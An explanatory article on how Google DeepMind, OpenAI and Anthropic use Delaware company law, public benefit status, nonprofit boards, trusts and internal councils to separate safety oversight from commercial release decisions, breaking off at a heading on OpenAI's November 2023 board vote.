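# How AI companies separate safety oversight from commercial decisions: boards, trusts and committees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

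## Why AI companies try to separate safety decisions from product decisions

Companies that build advanced AI models earn their money by releasing them. Before a release, they test each model for dangerous abilities and faults, and the results are sometimes a reason to test further, add safeguards or not release the model at all. The decision to release a model to staff, customers or the public therefore involves both safety and revenue, and in most companies the same managers are responsible for both.

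Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) have tried to give part of that decision to people with less at stake in the revenue. Their unusual-looking arrangements use standard parts of company law, mostly that of Delaware, the state where most large American companies are incorporated.

Separate safety oversight is supposed to prevent the kind of situation alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that began in August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team asked for more time for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) and that the company overrode the request so that it could launch before a competitor. This is one side's account, as summarised in the lecture slides *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026).

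### The ordinary chain of command

Stockholders own a corporation, but the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts its business under the direction of a board of directors, which normally acts by majority vote. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, who hires the managers, who hire everyone else. A safety researcher who wants to stop a launch has to persuade someone higher up this chain.

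Directors are accountable to stockholders. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without a reason. When Anthropic explained why it wanted a different arrangement, it listed other ties: stockholders elect the directors, only stockholders can sue them for failing in their duties, and companies often pay directors partly in stock. Customers and the general public have none of these powers.

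Delaware directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully, to the corporation and its stockholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a stockholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tried to broaden these duties. He argued that most Meta stockholders also own shares in hundreds of other companies, so directors who raise Meta's profits at the expense of the wider economy hurt their own stockholders. The judge, Laster (2024), dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to people as investors in that one company and must seek to maximise its long-term value for them.

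Laster's opinion also describes how owners can gain from harm. If a factory chooses a cheaper process that pollutes more, its owners collect all the extra profit but feel only a little of the pollution, which spreads over the surrounding community. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. An AI release creates one when it harms people who never bought the product. For example, if a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the developer still keeps the subscription fee even though the hospital suffers the damage.

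Courts do make companies pay for some of the harm they cause. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user. Meta's share of the award was $4.2 million, less than its average hourly profit in 2021, when it made $39.3 billion, or about $4.5 million an hour. Meta may eventually pay more, because one verdict can lead to many others.

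In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, draws on the history of harmful products to reject the textbook idea that stockholders profit only after a company has met everyone else's legitimate claims. His examples include tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. He writes that investors often get back more than they invested from companies that never fully compensate society for the harm they cause. He expects AI to be worse in one respect, because the rewards for reaching the market first are so large, and he thinks big institutional investors add to the pressure by demanding quick returns.

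An ordinary board can still choose caution. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally leave a decision alone if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal conflict of interest. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), an essay on the Meta ruling, stresses that a board may choose to spare outsiders from harm, although nobody can compel it to. Directors who knowingly break the law for profit breach their duty of loyalty, however much the stockholders gain, so if a statute forbids a release, knowingly going ahead would breach that duty as well as the statute. When a release is legal, the directors can decide whether to go ahead, but the people who can replace them have a financial reason to prefer the more profitable option.

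How often safety and commercial goals conflict is debatable. Anthropic believes that public benefit and commercial success are compatible in most day-to-day decisions, and that special governance matters for rare, extreme events.

### Four levers

A company that wants to give outsiders more weight can change what duty its directors owe, who appoints them, who holds a veto, and which reports each of these groups receives. The most durable changes go into the charter, or certificate of incorporation, which sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and their voting rights.

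Changing the duty is legally straightforward. Laster pointed out that a charter can confine the company to a narrow purpose, limit its directors' powers or rewrite their duties. The public benefit corporation, described below, offers a ready-made way to do this. A charter can go further, as OpenAI's has since 2025 with a special clause on safety.

The power to appoint directors probably matters more. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, define accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace someone. Delaware allows a charter to give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Special classes of stock can also give someone a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6 percent of the equity but a majority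 of the votes, because his special shares carried ten votes each. Those shares keep a founder in control, but a company can also use special stock to give control to people responsible for protecting its mission.

A nonprofit parent or a purpose trust can hold such voting power for a mission. A nonprofit parent has no stockholders and controls a for-profit company beneath it, as the OpenAI Foundation does with OpenAI's business. The trustees of a purpose trust hold property for a stated aim, not for named people as in a family trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust that holds a special class of shares with the right to elect directors.

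Fried and Reiter, legal scholars at Harvard, use the term "mission guardians" for the people in these posts, whom investors did not choose and who can override investors for the sake of a mission. A company that installs guardians must believe that it should serve society as well as its investors, that directors whom investors appoint will not do so reliably, and that guardians will. Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians will. Critics usually say that guardians do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own stock. Fried and Reiter add that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much, and damage both the investors and the mission.

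They also object that even if perfect guardians hold back a company's product for safety's sake, competitors without guardians will rush to sell something like it. This objection is serious when several companies have models of about equal ability. It is weaker when the cautious company is ahead, because a delay then gives more time before anyone else can do the same harm.

The power to veto a release can belong to the board or to a board committee, a smaller group of directors to whom the board delegates some of its authority. Under Delaware law, a committee can exercise nearly all the board's powers, though it cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve most matters that the law requires stockholders to vote on. A committee can stop a release only if its mandate gives it that power, and an advisory committee can only recommend that someone else do so. The board can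 ordinarily dissolve a committee it set up, unless the charter or an outside agreement protects the committee.

Directors meet occasionally and know mostly what managers tell them, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. Strine says outside directors can be tempted to see themselves as "bit players in a theatrical production scripted by the CEO". He cites the board of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its respectable members apparently did not know that the company's supposed protection against a fall in its stock consisted of more Enron stock. For companies that use AI, he recommends a committee that specialises in the risks of the core business, whereas many companies give every compliance question to the audit committee. He also wants pay to depend on more than sales. Delaware law already requires boards to maintain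 some system for monitoring the risks most critical to the business, but it does not specify what they must conclude from the reports.

An "independent director" is usually one who is not an employee and has no close business or family tie to the company. Stock exchanges publish detailed tests for this. Delaware's rules on conflicted transactions use a related idea, the "disinterested" director, who has no material personal interest in the matter. A gain that all stockholders share does not count as such an interest, so a director with $50 million in company stock can still be disinterested about a launch that would raise the share price. Independence in this sense helps protect a company from favours to the chief executive and from side deals, but offers little protection against a director who thinks like a stockholder.

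### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company that has stockholders and can list its shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021, and OpenAI's operating company became one in October 2025. Sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter govern these companies.

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. Section 365 requires the directors to balance three interests: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute doesn't weight or rank these interests, or set a minimum for any of them.

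The legal test for a balancing decision is very lenient. The directors have met their duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Someone challenging a decision on the last condition has to show that no sensible person would have approved it, so a decision that most people consider unwise can still pass.

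Section 365 gives directors a second protection. Unless a director had a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, though a charter can provide otherwise. Delaware companies can use their charters to excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so this rule allows a charter to excuse a failure to balance. Since 2020 the statute has also made clear that owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict.

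Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the interests, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The balancing requirement gives no rights to the public or to people the company affects, though someone injured by a product may have a claim under other law.

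In a private PBC worth $100 billion, a plaintiff needs roughly $2 billion in stock to sue. Once the company lists its shares, $2 million is enough. A stock market listing therefore allows many more investors to sue, but the right to sue is still limited to investors.

Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must cover the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore chooses the criteria for its own assessment. A company may commit to publishing the statement or seeking outside certification, but Delaware requires neither. The law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) notes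 that many other states also ask for outside evaluation, a designated benefit director or officer, and public annual reports.

It has become easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC once needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to remove its public benefit from its charter. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* repealed that rule on 16 July 2020, and section 363 now covers only mergers that involve nonprofit corporations. PBCs now follow the general procedure in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, including the version in force since 1 August 2026. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. A class of shares gets its own vote if the change would damage that class's rights.

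A public benefit corporation (PBC) can give up that status if its board and the holders of a majority of its stock agree, unless its charter requires a larger vote. If the charter requires, say, 75 percent, removing that requirement also takes 75 percent. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a PBC under Nevada law for about a year before it went back to being an ordinary corporation.

### A board gives up $1 billion

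Suppose a private PBC worth $100 billion has a new model ready for sale. Its testers have found that the model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks, and they don't yet know whether the safeguards will work. They want three more months, but the delay would cost $1 billion in revenue.

The directors read the test results, question the heads of safety and sales, and vote to wait. An investment fund with 3 percent of the shares sues, arguing that the board gave too little weight to the stockholders' money. The fund owns enough stock to bring the case, but it will almost certainly lose, because the directors informed themselves, none of them had a personal interest in the delay, and a sensible person could accept losing $1 billion to avoid arming criminals.

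In another scenario, the same board sees the same test results but votes to release the model on schedule. The directors reason that the safeguards will probably hold, that competitors sell similar models, and that the revenue will pay for more safety research. Criminals then use the model in a series of attacks. The victims cannot sue over the balance the board struck, but another stockholder with 3 percent of the shares can, and argues that the directors gave the public too little weight. The judge applies the same test and reaches the same result, even though the directors' own shares rose with the launch, because the decision was informed and disinterested and some sensible people would have made it.

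The second lawsuit is also less likely. Only stockholders can bring it, and they made money from the release unless the attacks later cost the company more than the release earned.

A board could still lose in court if its directors voted without looking at the test results, because their decision would not be informed. A director who privately owned a large part of the model's biggest customer would have a conflict of interest, and knowingly approving an illegal release would be disloyal in any Delaware company. These failings concern how the board decided and whether it obeyed the law. Directors who avoid them may give safety a great deal of weight or very little.

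Directors of an ordinary corporation could probably defend the same delay by arguing that giving up the $1 billion avoids lawsuits and keeps customers' trust, which serves stockholders in the long run. A PBC board can instead say openly that it gave up the money for the sake of strangers and that stockholders may never get it back. It is less clear whether an ordinary board could safely be so frank. The essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that Delaware does not require boards to pursue profit at the cost of harms they want to avoid, while Laster describes a duty to maximise long-term value for stockholders. The PBC form resolves this doubt in favour of caution, which is a useful but modest benefit.

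Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about its own status as a public benefit corporation. That status gave its directors legal room to weigh the public interest, but it did not make them accountable to the public or change their incentives. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* similarly argues that the corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise". Stockholders who dislike the three-month delay and hold a majority of the votes can usually replace the directors who voted for it with others who will release the model, without suing.

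## Google DeepMind: from a promised ethics board to internal safety councils

Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that is now part of Google DeepMind, in January 2014 and has been its only shareholder since. DeepMind's founders therefore needed Google's consent to keep safety decisions out of its control. As a term of the sale, Google promised them an ethics board. The founders then spent years asking for legal independence, which Google finally refused in 2021.

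### The 2014 ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Google bought the company for $600 million. The most detailed account of the terms is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843* that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games, so Hassabis did not need to sell and the founders could make demands.

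One of these was an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. Google agreed to the board but did not confirm it when announcing the purchase, and the public learned of it from a leak. The Guardian asked both companies about the board several times over the next three years. DeepMind would not say who belonged to it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met, although senior staff cited it as a sign that the company was a leader in AI ethics.

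Hodson found that a contract backed the promise. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. According to Hodson's source, the agreement had solid legal force and prevented Google from taking over the technology on its own. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

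If this description is right, the board could have kept a technology from the company that had paid for it, which is more than most safety committees can do. But that power depended on the arrival of AGI, and in those years DeepMind was supplying software for jobs such as cooling Google's data centres and warning hospital doctors about their patients. A board with this mandate could exist for many years with nothing to decide. It is also unclear who would have decided that a system counted as AGI.

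Once the sale closed, Google owned DeepMind outright and so controlled both sides of any contract between them. Because the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, the founders' protection would have depended on whether someone outside Google had the right to enforce the agreement. Neither company has published the terms.

Hodson also describes two informal sources of Hassabis's influence over Google. Hundreds of talented researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, especially in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Hassabis could use this influence without asking a board, but it would last only as long as he ran the laboratory and its successes continued.

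### The talks on legal independence

The founders also tried to take DeepMind out of Google's direct control. Parmy Olson, who reported on the talks for the Wall Street Journal and later wrote *Supremacy*, described their plan in an interview, *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024). DeepMind would become a "global interest corporation", close to a nonprofit and modelled partly on the United Nations. If it ever built AGI, an ethics board of very senior public figures would oversee it. The founders approached Barack Obama, Al Gore and people connected with the UN and various universities, and Olson says some of those approached agreed to serve.

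These board members would have been mission guardians in Fried and Reiter's sense, since Google would not have chosen them and they could have overruled it. DeepMind would still have needed someone to fund its losses, which were £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019.

Google called off the talks in April 2021, and Hassabis told staff on a video call, according to Olson's report in the Journal, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders had argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were researching. Google replied that a nonprofit structure made no sense after all the money it had put in, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a May 2021 article in The Verge.

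Google's refusal is understandable, because it would have kept paying for research that other people controlled, and the founders had little to offer in return. They could have kept their company before the sale, but by 2021 they could only threaten to resign, which would have left Google with the laboratory and its computers. Olson blames the cost of AI research, which in her view pulled both DeepMind and OpenAI towards large companies that seek profit and growth. The order of events also mattered, because OpenAI and Anthropic took billions from large technology companies too, but set up their unusual governance arrangements without first selling the whole company to one of them.

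DeepMind gave a milder account in a statement to The Verge, saying it had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" (Alphabet is Google's parent company) and had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. That is hard to reconcile with Olson's account of an attempt to break away. Her account is more detailed and includes the names of people the founders invited, though DeepMind may well have considered more modest structures at other times.

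On the same video call, Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Verge identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly the company's highest review board. Olson's report did not cover what had happened to the 2014 board. DeepMind's founders had wanted to protect its work from Google, but the people now reviewing that work were mostly Google managers.

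### Two short trials of outside review

While these talks went on, DeepMind and Google each tried giving outsiders a role. DeepMind did so first, through the health division it opened under Suleyman in February 2016. The division's main product, an app called Streams, warned hospital staff when a patient's condition was getting worse. The app needed National Health Service records, and many people disliked the idea of a Google company holding them, so Suleyman set up a panel of independent reviewers. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had nine members, including Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, who led it, and Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*.

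The panel had wide powers to investigate. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) says the reviewers could ask any question, explore any area and reach their own conclusions. *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) adds that the reviewers had full access to the division's work. They met quarterly and published an annual report. In the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, one reviewer describes the panel as a sort of watchdog that gave advice and drew public attention to failings.

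In June 2018 the panel criticised the company that had created it, calling on DeepMind Health to be "more transparent about its business model" and to explain how it made its money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). DeepMind published a reply. An ordinary internal committee would probably have raised the point privately, if at all.

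The panel could not make DeepMind act on its advice. Mike Bracken, who had previously run the British government's digital service, resigned over this in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. According to Hodson's sources, Bracken had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, the outside members of a company's board, and Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Huppert thought Bracken had underrated the arrangement, because the reviewers owed DeepMind no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly, which directors usually cannot. A panel member could hardly have had both a director's full power over decisions and complete freedom to criticise them in public. Other reviewers also had doubts about their access to information, the force of their recommendations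 and DeepMind's independence from Google, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

The panel ended without anyone overruling it, because Google moved the work to a part of the company where the panel had no role. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health into its own new health division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind now said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that the change did not mean Google could use the data in other products. The panel had no say in the transfer. *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*, a press report reprinted by BIIA, attributes the panel's end to the fact that it had governed DeepMind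 Health as a British entity, and the division was now to be part of something global.

In spring 2019 Google created its own external advisory council to guide its "responsible development of AI". The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year to discuss matters such as military uses of AI, algorithms that treat groups of people differently, and how AI might help authoritarian states. Google cancelled it barely more than a week later, amid controversy over several of its members (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

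The council did so little work that its failure is weak evidence about outside review in general, though it does show the importance of choosing members whom staff and the public will accept. The health panel is more informative. It had respected members, access to the company's work and permission to publish, and it operated for more than two years, but it had no legal right to continue.

### The councils since the merger with Google Brain

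For its first nine years inside Google, DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged it with Google Brain, an AI research group based in California. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind in the AI race. The new unit, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products, so the people who review its safety now work for an organisation whose success depends on releasing a competitive product.

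Two internal councils do much of the reviewing. In April, Google DeepMind (2025) described the AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. Legg, a co-founder and now chief AGI scientist, leads it. The council works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, a review group whose co-chairs include Google DeepMind's chief operating officer. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that this second council monitors new risks and reviews teams' ethics and safety assessments.

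Legg and the chief operating officer are both executives of the laboratory whose work they review. This gives them advantages over DeepMind Health's reviewers. They know the models well, hear about problems early, and are senior enough to tell a team to stop. But they also share responsibility for the laboratory's results, and they have no outside appointment to fall back on if they disagree with Google's chief executive.

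### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy on severe risks from advanced models, in May 2024. The current version, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the risks of AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control.

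Google DeepMind has defined Critical Capability Levels for each area. A model reaches one when its abilities could cause severe harm without added safeguards. For weapons, this means the model could help people with low or medium resources do additional harm on a severe scale. A model reaches the highest level for AI research when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but less than severe.

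Staff test each new model against these thresholds before its first release outside the company. They also set alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the original risk.

If a model reaches none of the thresholds, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable for release. If it reaches one, staff develop safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and checking who its users are. They then test these safeguards by attacking them, and estimate the remaining risk. For a critical level, they must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to release. The model can be released only after "the appropriate governance function"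 finds the remaining risk acceptable.

This amounts to a veto, but it is hard to tell who holds it. In the Framework's three-sentence governance section, Google DeepMind writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels of the organisation and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for passing problems upwards. The section does not name a council, an officer or a board, so the approving body could be the Responsibility and Safety Council, a committee of Google executives or someone else, and it could differ from one model to the next. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, praises the added thresholds but calls the governance section thin and objects that the policy still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

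The governance section also does not mention Alphabet's board of directors. At least once a year, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the Framework and an assessment of how well the company has followed it. Alphabet's board might be one of these bodies, but the wording does not require that it receive a report on any particular release. Google DeepMind also says it aims to share relevant information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but only where sharing would help to make frontier AI safer.

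The approving body has considerable freedom in weighing the risk and may consider which other models are already public. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release adds little danger if a competitor already sells an equally capable model with few safeguards. This is sensible for a single decision, since a criminal who can already use one such model gains little from a second. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges this collective action problem in the Framework, writing that some of its safeguards will protect society effectively only if other developers adopt similar ones.

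The policy also openly treats the effect on innovation as a factor in choosing safeguards. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends moderately strong protection against theft and argues that anything stronger is probably not worth the "costs to innovation". Safeguards in general should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". A reviewer who approved a risky but valuable release could therefore defend the decision under the policy, much as the directors of a public benefit corporation could defend either approving or refusing it in court.

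Some uses of a model fall partly outside the process. Google DeepMind may skip the full assessment for low-risk trials, for example with a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. Safeguards against misuse are required only for releases outside the company, because Google DeepMind believes that background checks and limits on access are enough to control its own staff. The rules on AI research and loss of control also cover high-risk uses inside the company, where an unreliable model could do damage before it is released to customers.

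### Pressure and reorganisation in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported on 10 August that Google DeepMind had suffered delayed models, prominent departures and a public fight with its staff over defence contracts, and that insiders wondered whether Google had lost its way in the AI race. The delays alone do not show that a safety veto is working, because models also slip when they perform badly or key staff leave. Delays of this kind can make safety review harder, since everyone is then waiting for the next release.

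In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes the dispute over defence work, writing that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign a particular contract with the Pentagon, and that Google then signed it without restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The author, who had warned the managers and later resigned, considers the terms weaker than those OpenAI obtained. This is one critic's account, and it concerns a customer contract rather than a model release. It is still relevant to the founders' original worry, because in this case staff who objected to how Google used their technology could argue, protest or leave, but had no body that could refuse on their behalf.

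On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, succeeded him as chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) put the change in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Google was also concentrating its AI leadership at its Mountain View headquarters, with an emphasis on quick results.

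Several engineers told Fortune (2026) they feared that losing Hassabis meant the end of the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that London remained central and DeepMind kept its research autonomy. The engineers' fear makes sense given Hodson's 2019 account, in which much of DeepMind's independence came from its researchers' loyalty to Hassabis and Google's wish to keep him content. No contract or charter could pass that influence on to his successor.

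Later that month, news emerged that Google planned to move its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of DeepMind in early September and into global affairs, the part of Google that deals with governments and lobbying. The team assesses the risks of Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported concern inside the company that the move could make the team less independent and less able to find dangers in new models.

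In principle, moving the team could have made it more independent. Banks often separate the staff who check risks from those who make loans, so that nobody has to criticise the manager who sets their pay. Google's risk assessors would no longer work under an executive whose main task is to deliver the next Gemini. But global affairs also has an interest in the assessments, because its staff must defend Google's products to politicians and regulators, and an alarming report makes that harder. Distance from the engineers is also a practical problem, because assessors need early versions of a model and frank conversations with the people who trained it.

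The effect of the move depends largely on details that Google can decide for itself. According to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, and other teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would stay where they were. If so, Google was dividing its safety staff between two departments rather than removing them all from the laboratory. A serious disagreement between the assessors and the developers would then probably have to go to Google's top management, where the two lines of authority first meet.

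### The value of a rich parent

One advantage of a safety group inside Google is money, which an independent group would find hard to get. Google kept DeepMind going through years of heavy losses, when a start-up would have had to find new investors or rush out a product. In 2026 Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion, largely to support its AI ambitions. Because it earns most of its income from advertising, it can survive a three-month delay to one model that could put a laboratory short of cash out of business.

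Google also has security teams and infrastructure that protect far more than AI. The Framework relies on these to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Senior executives can also make decisions that apply to all of Google's products at once. An executive on an internal council can often order a change directly, whereas DeepMind Health's reviewers relied on others to act on the criticism they published.

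These advantages help only when Google's leaders want to be careful. Google can afford a delay, but it was still under strong pressure in 2026 to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and larger spending gives investors more reason to expect results. If the leaders decided that a council was too cautious, they could change its members, narrow its task or move its staff without a stockholder vote or the agreement of anyone outside the company.

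The Frontier Safety Framework cannot protect a council against this, because it is a voluntary policy that Google DeepMind can rewrite when it chooses. The company published four versions of it in the first two years. A clause in Alphabet's charter or a contract with an outside party could provide protection.

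## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI began with the legal independence that DeepMind's founders could not get from Google. A nonprofit controlled it, and investors could not vote on the nonprofit's directors. In November 2023, four of those directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors had agreed to leave the board.

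### A nonprofit with investors

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Because OpenAI had no stockholders, its directors elected their own successors, and only they could remove a director. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities such as OpenAI but don't run them.

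The founders soon needed more money for computers than donors were likely to give, and by 2017 they wanted a for-profit arm. Musk wanted to control it, but the other founders refused, and he left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that already employed about 100 people, most of the staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. It later committed up to $13 billion in total and came to hold 49 percent of the operating business, according to Fried and Reiter.

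OpenAI warned investors, in a purple box at the start of their paperwork, that they could lose everything, that the mission took precedence over profit, and that they would be wise to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

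OpenAI's directors apparently had a duty only to the mission, unlike the directors of a public benefit corporation. The 2019 announcement also said that OpenAI was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make it hard to put safety first.

Brockman applied the same principle to Microsoft, which had become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license technology to fund its research but had no obligation to do so, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission.

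### The cap on returns

OpenAI called its for-profit arm a "capped-profit" company because it limited how much each investor could earn. For first-round investors, the limit was 100 times the original stake. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion.

If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If it earned $300 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Its founders thought that was possible, and expected that if OpenAI succeeded, it would create far more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

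OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to fall. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online forum post. Under a cap of eight times the investment, an investor who put in $100 million could keep at most $800 million. If the return were $1.5 billion, the other $700 million would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also loosened the rule by letting the caps rise 20 percent a year from 2025, The Economist reported in 2023. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would rise to more than 200 times in four years.

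The cap on investors' returns determined who would receive very large profits but had little bearing on whether to release a risky product. An investor that has tripled its money under a cap of 100 times its investment still gains from the next sale, as an ordinary stockholder does. Protection for safety came from the board's control of the company, which the directors could use well only if they knew what the company was doing.

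### What the directors knew about releases

Much of the evidence about the board comes from testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who joined the board in late 2021, testified that Altman did not give the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Local News Matters (2026).

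OpenAI and Microsoft had created a Deployment Safety Board, an internal group separate from the board of directors, to review potentially risky models before release. Toner thought its procedures became "less slapdash" over time, but the directors could not rely on being told when someone bypassed it. After GPT-4's release in 2023, the directors learned that Microsoft had released a version without the group's approval. Altman had also failed to tell them that OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an article on the trial.

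Witnesses gave different accounts of GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI released in November 2023. Toner said that it came out without a safety review and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had exempted a new model from review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). A short item on the site TokenFeed adds that Murati checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and made sure the model was reviewed.

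If TokenFeed is right, OpenAI did review the model and Toner was mistaken. Sutskever, who had been both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, said in an October 2025 deposition that he did not know whether the review had happened. The directors could legally have stopped any release, but two of them could not establish whether this model had passed the company's own safety check.

### The vote on 17 November

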